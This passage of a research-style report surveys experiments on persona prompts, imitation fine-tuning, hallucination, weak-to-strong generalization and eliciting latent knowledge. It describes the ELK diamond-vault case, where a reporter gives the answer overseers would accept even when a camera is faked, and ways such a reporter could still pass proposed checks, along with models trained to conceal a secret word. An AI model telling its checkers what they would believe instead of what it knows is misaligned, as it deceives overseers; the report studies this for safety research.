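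When a model lacks a fact, it is in a worse position than the evaluators who scored 50%. Suppose two notes describe the chemist's new compound in the same professional language, and one gives the melting point as 146 °C and the other as 143 °C. Only one writer read the instrument correctly, but both will look equally expert to the model.

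## Experiments on asking a model to answer as an expert

A user who can't write like a chemist can still tell the model to answer as one. Many guides to using language models recommend persona prompts, which are instructions such as "You are an expert in chemistry". If a model treats the instruction as evidence about the reply's author, it should give more of the answers that experts give. But the instruction might change only the reply's vocabulary and layout. Researchers have tested this by giving models personas and asking them questions with known answers.

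### The right expert against the wrong one

The early evidence was favourable. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz et al., 2023) tested Vicuna-13B, a post-trained model with 13 billion parameters, on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The prompt, tried in six wordings, asked the model which option it would choose if it were a certain kind of expert. For a question in high school computer science, this could be an expert in that subject, in another technical subject or in an unrelated field such as law.

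In all four fields of MMLU, personas of experts in the subject scored highest on average, followed by experts in related subjects and then experts in unrelated ones. The order was the same for ChatGPT. The pattern was unclear in subjects where Vicuna scored close to the 25% it would get by guessing, such as high school macroeconomics. This makes sense if a persona can only select among answers the model already has.

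However, Salewski and colleagues did not test the models without a persona. Suppose that a model gets 60% of computer science questions right both with no persona and as a computer scientist, but 55% as a lawyer. Comparing the two experts would show a five-point advantage for the computer scientist, although the user would gain nothing by asking for one. They did include neutral personas such as "average student", and with ChatGPT these did about as well as experts in related subjects.

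The persona also revealed which exam the question came from. Accuracy rose when Salewski and colleagues switched to MMLU's official prompt, which names the subject, and they suggest the name may have given the model additional clues. Some of the expert persona's advantage may therefore come from naming a subject, such as "computer science", rather than from the word "expert".

### Comparisons with no persona

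Zheng, Pei and colleagues added the missing control in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023). They tested 162 personas: 112 occupations and 50 other roles, such as "mother" or "friend". Nine post-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered 2,410 MMLU questions. With four prompt templates, the full design requires about 1.6 million answers from each model.

No persona made the model significantly more accurate than using no persona. Most had no detectable effect, and some lowered accuracy. Personas from the same field as the question did better than those from other fields by 0.4 percentage points, a difference that was statistically significant (p < 0.01) but too small to matter to a user.

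Zheng and colleagues also looked up which persona had done best on each question. Accuracy rose considerably when they counted only that persona's answer. But choosing the persona afterwards favors lucky guesses, so the rise doesn't show that the model contains the right expert for each question. If the answers from just ten of the 162 personas were independent random guesses among the four options, at least one would be right on 94% of questions. Methods that chose the persona in advance did little better than picking one at random, and on one model they did worse.

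Expert personas did better in a later experiment. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine post-trained models on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks, including mathematics, law and TruthfulQA. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B had the best result, improving significantly in 37% of tasks when it answered as a fairly specialised expert. Gemma-2-27B, answering as a very specialised expert, got worse in 22% of tasks and improved in 11%.

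The gains came from personas that another model wrote after reading each question. For a question about rounding, for example, the persona might be an expert in "properties of the ceiling function". Such a persona gives the model a hint about the question's topic and perhaps how to solve it. The ordinary personas, such as "an expert in math", had a positive average effect that was not statistically significant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not include a control that gave the model the topic without mentioning an expert, which could separate the effect of expertise from that of the hint.

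Telling a model an irrelevant detail, such as that its name was Yumi or its favourite colour was green, lowered its accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in some cases. These figures are for the worst of twelve names or six colours, so chance makes them larger than a typical drop. But irrelevant personas also lowered accuracy significantly on average. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

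### Better manner, fewer correct answers

Personas more clearly affect how a reply is written. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared replies to 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. Replies with a role did best on requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology, where a structured reply that explains the risks is useful in itself. Replies without a role did better on conceptual questions in finance, law, science and technology, where a short, plain explanation was more useful. The paper concludes that personas mainly reshape replies and do not broadly improve the model's abilities.

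Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas helped on some tasks and hurt on others in six post-trained models. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another language model grades out of 10, long personas raised grades by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and technology, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding.

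Hu and colleagues say that the science persona added no factual knowledge and that its better grade came from a structured format, which the grading model scored higher. In their mathematics example, the model was asked for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only one of the 36 outcomes, a double one, totals less than 3. When asked to answer as a mathematics expert, it counted nine such outcomes.

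They suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts. Models whose training put more weight on such instructions lost more accuracy on MMLU, which fits this idea but does not establish it. In models trained on long worked solutions, nearly any persona raised the grades for reasoning, coding and science, and the matching expert helped no more than a random one. The extra text seems to have helped these models by prompting longer reasoning.

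### Asking for someone who knows less

If a model tracks what different people know, it should also be able to answer as someone who has less information than it does. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) tested this in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* by simulating a crowd. Their prompt described a person, such as Ms. Huang, who had to answer a factual question without looking anything up and guess if unsure. They ran each question with 1,500 different names. For five of the ten questions, they could compare the results with the answers 52 people gave in an earlier study.

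The table gives the median answer, with the interquartile range (the 75th percentile minus the 25th) in brackets. Davinci is the base version of GPT-3, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are post-trained.

| Question | Correct answer | Real people | Davinci | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
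| 100 °C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) | 340 (0) |

A range of 0 means that at least half of the simulated people gave exactly the same answer. Aher and colleagues call this a hyper-accuracy distortion. They also asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old girl estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. She correctly divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour to get 3,982 hours and converts this to 166 days.

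Aher and colleagues suspect that post-training is the cause, because developers use it to make models more truthful. The comparison with davinci supports this, but the models also differed in other ways that OpenAI had not published. Post-training is not sufficient, since the smallest post-trained model they tested gave a median of 3 for the number of keys on a piano. A model must also have learned the right number before it can give it for every speaker it simulates.

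Other experiments got models to answer somewhat like less knowledgeable speakers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked models to answer as people with six different levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate. Each level raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, or about 3.5 points from lowest to highest. The gap between a real person without any schooling and a real graduate would be far larger on physics, law and algebra. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with education as expected in more than half of the tasks, while the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relationship.

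Child personas had a larger effect. Salewski and colleagues had ChatGPT describe 196 types of car as people of various ages, and a separate program used the descriptions to identify the cars in photographs. The program was right about 4% of the time with descriptions written as a two-year-old and 54.9% of the time with those written as a twenty-year-old. But the descriptions written as a two-year-old use simple words and leave out details, so the lower accuracy may reflect how a young child talks as much as what the child knows.

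In another test, Vicuna repeatedly chose between two slot machines and saw what each choice paid. Its earnings rose with the age of the persona it was asked to adopt, from a small child up to age 20. All the personas saw the same kind of results, so here the persona changed how the model used the information it was given.

The simulated crowd is also relevant to asking a model to answer as an expert. If GPT-4 gives 660 °C for Ms. Huang, it will presumably also give 660 °C for a metallurgist, which will be correct. But this would not be evidence that the model had inferred what a metallurgist knows, because it gives the same answer for people who don't know. The model is presenting its own answer as an expert's, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that an expert persona may still make users trust it more.

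A model might also have a good estimate of what people know and fail to use it. The measurements on OLMo-2 showed that post-training can make a model worse at matching the answer frequencies specified in a prompt. To test for this kind of failure, one could ask GPT-4 directly what share of adults know the melting point of aluminium. If it gave a realistic figure but its simulated adults all answered 660, the fault would be in how it simulates people rather than in its information about them.

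### Why an expert persona may have little left to select

In the chemistry forum described at the beginning of this report, evidence that the author was a chemist raised the probability of the correct boiling point from 50% to 89%. A persona prompt could help a base model in the same way, but it may have little effect on an assistant.

Suppose post-training has already made an assistant answer as if there were a 98% chance that the author is a chemist. Since chemists on the forum are right 95% of the time and other people 35%, the assistant gives the right value a probability of 93.8% without a persona prompt. A prompt that made it certain the author is a chemist would raise this to 95%, a gain of only 1.2 points. Any harm from the extra text could easily cancel out that gain, as may have happened in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

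A persona can't improve either model's accuracy on the chemist's unpublished melting point; it can only make the reply sound more like that of someone who has measured it.

The usual statement that the speaker is an expert may also be poor evidence of expertise. Physicists rarely begin a paper by stating that they are experts in physics, so a base model may not predict expert text after such a sentence. A prompt that reads like the opening of a good paper might work better on a base model, but these persona experiments did not compare the two.

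### Whether models ignore the persona

A simpler explanation for the lack of gains is that the persona doesn't affect which answer a model gives. The table shows what should happen to accuracy on facts the model has stored, under this explanation and two versions of the previous one.

| Explanation | Base model as expert | Assistant as expert | Base model as novice | Assistant as novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
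| The persona selects stored knowledge, and the assistant already answers like an expert | Rises | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| The same, but post-training also makes the assistant avoid errors in every role | Rises | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| The model ignores the persona | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Accuracy on post-trained models alone can't distinguish between the last two explanations. Zheng and colleagues, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all tested post-trained models, so they provide no results for the base model columns.

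Other evidence also suggests that assistants do not ignore personas entirely. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and compared the results with those of 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". For every model and every set of questions, the answers varied more across personas than across paraphrases. The results for child personas also suggest that models respond to personas. But names and favourite colours change accuracy too, so a model can react to the words of a persona without inferring anything sensible about what the person knows. Some models may come close to ignoring personas on some questions, since two of the Qwen models that Zheng and colleagues tested did not respond significantly to any of the 162 personas.

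The davinci results come closest to testing a base model. Its simulated people disagreed widely, as real people do, which fits the first two explanations. But davinci may not have learned the answers. Its median answer for 100 °C in Fahrenheit was 100, which looks more like copying a number from the question than simulating Ms. Huang. Telling these apart would require checking whether davinci gives 212 when continuing a textbook sentence. Andreas's example of Pat and the vacuum chamber shows the expected effect in GPT-3, but it is a single example.

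A better test would use the base and post-trained versions of one model, such as OLMo-2, and only facts that both versions state correctly when completing a textbook sentence. Each version would answer as an expert, as a novice, as a person with an irrelevant trait (a favourite colour), and without a persona. Another condition would name the topic but no expert. The sampling temperature should be 1, because a low temperature would hide most of the differences between simulated people.

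The simulated novices' errors should also resemble those of real novices, because extra mistakes alone could mean that the persona had only disrupted the model, as in the dice problem. If asked for the melting point of aluminium, a model that understood what each group knows would answer 660 °C as a metallurgist, but as members of the public it would give widely scattered answers with a median near 240 °C.

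## Training experiments with teachers who know more or less than the model

A persona prompt leaves a model's parameters unchanged, but developers can also train the model to predict the answers of another speaker, called the teacher. Gao's argument implies that if the teacher knows more than the model, the model will learn to state things it has no way of knowing. If the teacher knows less, the model may learn to repeat the teacher's mistakes even where it has better information. Researchers have tested both cases by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a fairly small set of examples.

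### Copying ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, many developers tried to reproduce it cheaply by fine-tuning weaker, freely available models on its answers. Some reported that their models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning a version of GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online and about 37,000 other ChatGPT answers.

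About 70 crowd workers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer, and rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better. The copies did less well on tests of factual knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects covered in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Model | Before imitation | After imitating general conversations | After imitating 6,000 short factual answers |
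|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The copies had learned ChatGPT's manner from the general conversations. GPT-4 judged 57% of the original LLaMA's answers authoritative in tone, compared with 98% to 99% of the copies' answers. When ChatGPT used a list, the copy with the most training also used one 81% of the time, while the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time. When asked how one method of reinforcement learning improves on another, the best copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had. But the copy's answer was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

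Gudibande and colleagues cite Gao and warn that imitating a better model may train the weaker one to guess. Their results fit this warning but don't establish it, because they did not measure how often the models guessed or declined to answer. The test also requires an exact match with a reference answer, so an imitating model that has picked up a conversational style could be marked wrong on facts it still has. The researchers suspect that the conversational training data conflicts with the tests.

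The gains from training on short factual answers probably don't come from new knowledge either. Six thousand examples can cover only a tiny part of Wikipedia, and the paper describes fine-tuning mainly as a way to get a model to use knowledge it already has. Using a larger base model raised scores much more than adding imitation data did.

### Teaching a model facts it does not have

To test for guessing, researchers need to know which training answers are new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) checked this for PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt, consisting of the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and 36% of the facts in their collection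 were unknown. For example, the model's answers for the location of a place called Benedict included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas, but the correct answer was Hubbard County.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size, each with a different share of facts it didn't know, and tested it on other questions. All the training answers were correct, so the teacher knew more than the model.

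The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and his co-authors stopped training at the best moment, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it had become worse at other questions. A simple equation described the test accuracy, in percent, at each stage:

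accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has fitted, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the training set consists of unknown facts, fitting all of them should lower accuracy by about four percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a training set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end of training.

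Fine-tuning on unknown facts lowered the model's accuracy even on questions it had previously answered correctly with all ten prompts. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, it got just 55.8% of these questions right, compared with 98.4% after the same training on facts it knew well. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

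Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to give answers that had no basis in what it had stored. That would be a strong form of Gao's effect, since the model guessed even when it had stored the answer. But memorising thousands of new facts might also overwrite old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) later described research in which the newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, which looks more like interference than a habit of guessing.

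Another test replaced the answers for the unknown facts with "I don't know". The table gives the results per 1,000 test questions after 50 passes through a training set in which half the facts were unknown.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 388 | 612 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 344 | 212 | 444 |

The model trained to decline gave 400 fewer wrong answers and only 44 fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% regardless of how long it trained. These results don't rule out interference, since learning one phrase should disturb a network less than learning thousands of separate facts.

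### What a model learns from questions it cannot answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how models guess. They hypothesized that when a model has no means of finding the answer to a training question, it can't easily learn to link that question to its answer. Instead, they proposed, it can reduce its average penalty by learning what kind of answer goes with such questions and giving them all the same blind guess. When a user later asks something equally unfamiliar, the model should fall back on that guess.

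An experiment tested this by training two copies of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first copy's training set, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the correct option for unfamiliar questions was always B or C, each half of the time. On new questions about familiar material, both models favoured the right option. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

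They then did the same with open trivia questions and three sets of training answers:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, it said "I don't know" more and more often instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers placed at random, it declined about equally often whether or not it was familiar with the subject.

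This is the clearest confirmation of Gao's argument. A model fine-tuned on melting points it cannot work out will learn to answer such questions with a plausible temperature, and it will do the same for the next compound. The explanation doesn't depend on the model's size, although fewer questions would be unfamiliar to a larger model.

The third training set also shows why a teacher that admits what it doesn't know may not help the student. "I don't know" is useful only on questions the student can't answer, and a better-informed teacher will say it on different questions. If ChatGPT declines only the questions it can't answer, a weaker model that copies it will still learn to guess at questions that ChatGPT can answer but the weaker model can't.

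Gekhman and his co-authors describe an experiment that supports this. Researchers fine-tuned a model on text from either a pretrained model or a version of it that could look things up. The model was less factual when it was trained on text from the version that could look things up. According to Gekhman and his co-authors, Meta took such findings into account when it trained Llama 3, by keeping the fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had already learned.

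### Two learners that fit the same answers

The people who write a model's training answers may also know less about a question than the model does. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. Because the camera image can be faked, the owners add a second part, the reporter, which can read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

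The owners train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answer. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. For instance, the predictor may represent what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The translator finds the diamond's position in that representation and picks the matching description. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

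| Situation | Camera shows | Person's answer | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | Diamond | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the first two situations can appear in the training data, because in the third nobody would know that "yes" was wrong. The two reporters give the same answers in those two situations, so they get the same training penalty, and adding more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them.

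Any mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse, because they favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 1,000 situations and get ten wrong, the direct translator will disagree with ten labels and the simulator with none. Christiano and colleagues remark that the simulator is in a sense the correct solution, because people did produce the labels.

The problem resembles predicting a speaker who has less information than the model. GPT-4 did this badly in an experiment where it gave the exact melting point of aluminium for nearly everyone it simulated, using its own information when it should not have. Here the owners want the system to use its own information, but the training answers reward it for leaving that information out.

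Training might still produce the translator, for example if translating is simpler than simulating a person. Christiano and his co-authors wanted a method that would work even if it isn't. *ELK prize results* reports that their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later offered prizes for proposals and received 197. One idea was to favour reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the simulator gives the same answer whenever the picture is the same. But a reporter could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations that a person would consider possible. Another idea was to penalise abrupt changes of answer between similar situations. That fails if the predictor stores its conclusions as something like sentences, because adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that greatly alters its meaning.

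These counterexamples are hypothetical. They show that a method could fail, but not which reporter an actual network would learn.

### Strong students of weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on real networks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model as the teacher and a large one as the student. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers to get a ceiling for its performance on the task.

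Their measure is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 72, the share is

(72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6.

A student that copied the teacher exactly, including its errors, would score 0, and a student that did as well as one trained on correct answers would score 1.

Students nearly always beat their teachers, though by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was slightly weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers. When predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%, and almost never more than 20%.

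The students copied some of their teachers' errors. With two possible answers, a student that was always right would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher was right, but the actual students often agreed noticeably more. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the training data was over. Burns and his co-authors note that with unlimited data this kind of training should end in perfect imitation, leaving the student no more accurate than its teacher.

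However, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to do so. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to learn if they don't match any pattern it already represents. The large model often already represents the correct answer, so it can learn to give that answer before it learns the small model's mistakes.

Burns and his co-authors strengthened this tendency by changing the training penalty to also favour confidence in the student's own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in ability. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before, worked better on chess, but it brought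 only small improvements on the language questions and none on predicting people's preferences.

Theory gives similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors that depend mainly on the teacher's accuracy and calibration, and on how closely the student fits the teacher's labels.

Two differences make the experiment easier than having people teach a model that knows more than they do. First, Burns and colleagues point out that their student models had learned from text written by people, much of it at the level of the correct answers. For the largest models, five examples in a prompt often worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct answers, so the knowledge was easy to bring out. An answer that no writer ever gave might be harder to bring out. Second, a language model has been trained on an enormous amount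 of human error. It may have learned to predict people's mistakes far better than GPT-4 could predict the mistakes of a small network, which would make the human simulator easier to learn.

### Alice and Bob

If a model has learned to give a less informed speaker's answer, its activations may still contain the better one. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a rule that produced systematic errors when the name was Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 25 + 13 = 48.

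Mallen and his co-authors trained probes to tell correct statements from incorrect ones, using only activations from prompts with Alice's name. They then applied them to prompts with Bob's name. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe might have learned to detect either one. The two differ in Bob's prompts, where the probes mostly continued to indicate the correct answer. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's.

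In a harder test, probes trained only on Alice's easiest questions were applied to Bob's hardest ones. This imitates a situation where people can check only simple cases. The score was the chance that a probe would rank a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Bob's own answers set a floor of 0.53, and Alice's set a ceiling of 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

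Probes in the middle layers followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. The results also varied by subject. On questions about capital cities, most models had barely learned Bob's errors, so the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and every method scored below the floor. With a gap that small, a difference of a few hundredths in the score can move the share recovered from well above zero to well below, so the share isn't very informative.

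A simpler use of the same measurements is to detect unusual behavior. Mallen and his co-authors recorded the normal outputs of the probes in all layers on Alice's easy questions and looked for departures from that pattern. The best version of this detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. The method required no examples of untruthful answers and did not have to identify the right answer.

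These models were unusually likely to represent the truth in Bob's prompts, because the same training required them to give it in Alice's. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic networks, which computed both the true and the false result, were also trained on both kinds of author. Because Alice is always right, the experiment cannot distinguish a probe that detects what is true from one that detects what Alice would say. To tell them apart, Mallen and colleagues would need an Alice who is sometimes wrong on questions where the model has the correct answer. If a human expert took Alice's place, only a probe that detects what is true could correct the expert's mistakes rather than repeat them.

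More recent work looks for knowledge that a model has learned to conceal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. They recovered the word both by using only the model's output and by analysing its activations. They call this a proof of concept, and a single word is a much smaller secret than a theory or a plan. *Split Personality Training* (2026) fine-tunes a second persona within the model to report what the first one leaves out, instead of analysing the activations.

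### Rewarding the right answer

Developers can also train a model by letting it produce its own answers and rewarding the correct ones. The training target is then what is true, as far as somebody can check it, rather than what a teacher would write. For the reaction heat that the chemist worked out on scrap paper, this rewards any method that leads to the right number, including writing out the steps, whereas imitation favours writing the number straight away, as she did.

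The reward must also make declining worthwhile. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the same questions with two reward schemes. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. Declining also lost 3 points in the first scheme but scored 0 in the second. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average.

| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering | Better choice if declining costs 3 | Better choice if declining costs 0 |
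|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (one of ten melting points) | −2.5 | Answer | Decline |
| 25% (one of four options) | −1.75 | Answer | Decline |
| 60% | 0 | Answer | Either |
| 90% | 1.5 | Answer | Answer |

As questions became less familiar, models trained with the first scheme guessed more often, and those trained with the second declined more often. Reward training therefore removes the problem that Gao described only if it scores "I don't know" above a mistake. If it scores them equally, the model learns to guess, just as it does when trained by a better-informed teacher.

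### When nobody can check the answer

Checking every claim in a long answer is slow and expensive, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the score. The reward model can also lack the knowledge needed to score an answer correctly. Kang and co-authors studied reward models on short biographies and on summaries of films and books. They used a program called FActScore to look up each claim, then added 2 points for every true one and subtracted 3 for every false one.

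They trained one reward model on scored answers by GPT-3.5, which contained many true claims that were unfamiliar to Llama 2. This reward model learned that unfamiliar claims tend to be true, so it scored claims that Llama 2 had made up far too highly. They trained another on scored answers by Llama 2 itself. The unfamiliar claims in these answers were mostly false, so this reward model learned to give them low scores. The table shows the average share of true claims after each kind of training.

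| Training of Llama 2 | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on Llama's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The imitating model invented a small yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy when asked about the television series *Sam and Friends*. The model with the more cautious reward output only that it was a series of short films with puppets. Kang and colleagues found that the more cautious model made no fewer true claims than the imitating model.

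Both reward models learned from scores that a program could look up. Many questions have no such score, so developers use people's judgments of which answer is better. A reward based on these judgments may favour confident answers, since Gudibande and his co-authors' crowd workers liked the copies' confident answers about as much as ChatGPT's. In Burns and his co-authors' experiments, students also recovered least from weak teachers when the task was to predict people's preferences.

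Developers can reward a model for declining to give the melting points of compounds when they know the answers and it does not. It should then also decline on the chemist's new compound if the question seems equally unfamiliar. But if the answer follows from published data and nobody has worked it out, a user would want the model to give it. Developers can reward correct answers to the questions they can check and hope that the model applies the same standard to the rest. As in the diamond example, however, a model that had learned to give whatever answer the checkers would accept would have earned the same rewards.

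## Comparisons with real experts and with later discoveries

The checkers' judgment matters less when the right answer comes from someone or something else. A real person can say what she thinks, and an event or a proof can later settle a question whose answer nobody could have looked up.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and then the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers per question from the model without selecting the best ones. They recruited 425 people to tell Dennett's answers from the model's.

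The 25 specialists in Dennett's work picked his answer from the five options 51% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. A specialist who recognised the real answer 39% of the time and guessed otherwise would also score 51%. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well, at 48%, while people with no background in philosophy did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, specialists chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

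Schwitzgebel and his co-authors warn that some of the model's answers had Dennett's style but not his views. The specialists judged which answer sounded most like him, so an answer stating a view he rejected could pass as his if it matched his style. To measure whether the model knew what Dennett thought, judges would have to compare positions, for example by reading summaries of each answer with his phrasing removed.

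Dennett had also published on philosophical questions for decades, so much of the relevant material was in the model's training text. The study is weaker evidence that the model could predict opinions he had never written down. He died in 2024, so nobody can check a new answer with him.

### A hundred Amazon reviewers

Most people leave far less text than Dennett did. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) studied 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen because each wrote very consistently. They gave six assistants three reviews by each person and asked for a review of a different kind of product in the same style.

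A separate program measured the distance in style between texts. The distance averaged 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people. Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as successful if it came within 0.265 of the samples. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. The other three models, DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT 5.2, never succeeded.

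Much of Gemini's lead probably came from copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same people. Gemini still produced 690 matches when a longer prompt told the models not to copy. One generated review repeated a complaint about how hard it was to convince Fitbit to add a feature, with the company's name changed to "the developers".

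Newer models may be better mimics, but the measure covers only style. A reviewer's opinion of a toaster depends on the toaster she bought, and the model had no purchase to describe, so it had to invent one. A model could also miss her style but still predict correctly that she would return the toaster. One could test whether a model can predict opinions by withholding a real review and asking the model what star rating the reviewer gave.

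### Models with an early cutoff date

Later discoveries are a harder test than expert opinions. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict the properties of an undiscovered element, including a density of about 6 grams per cubic centimetre. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered the element, gallium, in 1875 and first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a new measurement gave 5.9.

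Researchers could set a model the same task by training it only on text from before 1871. Such a model could in principle derive gallium's density, as Mendeleev did. The properties of neon, which chemists isolated in 1898, would be much harder to infer because the periodic table did not yet have a column for such gases. A fair test would score the two kinds of question separately.

The experiments with date-limited models described earlier don't show whether a model can anticipate later discoveries from earlier text alone. *Chronologic* measured only how well models keep to a period, and *Time-R1* used later news in its training.

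Such a test can also leak its answers. An old book may carry a modern introduction, or a catalogue may give the wrong date. The question itself can also leak information, as when asking a model trained on text up to 1890 about "the gas that glows red-orange in a tube" reveals that such a gas exists. If the model fails, it may be because too little text survives from the period to train a strong one.

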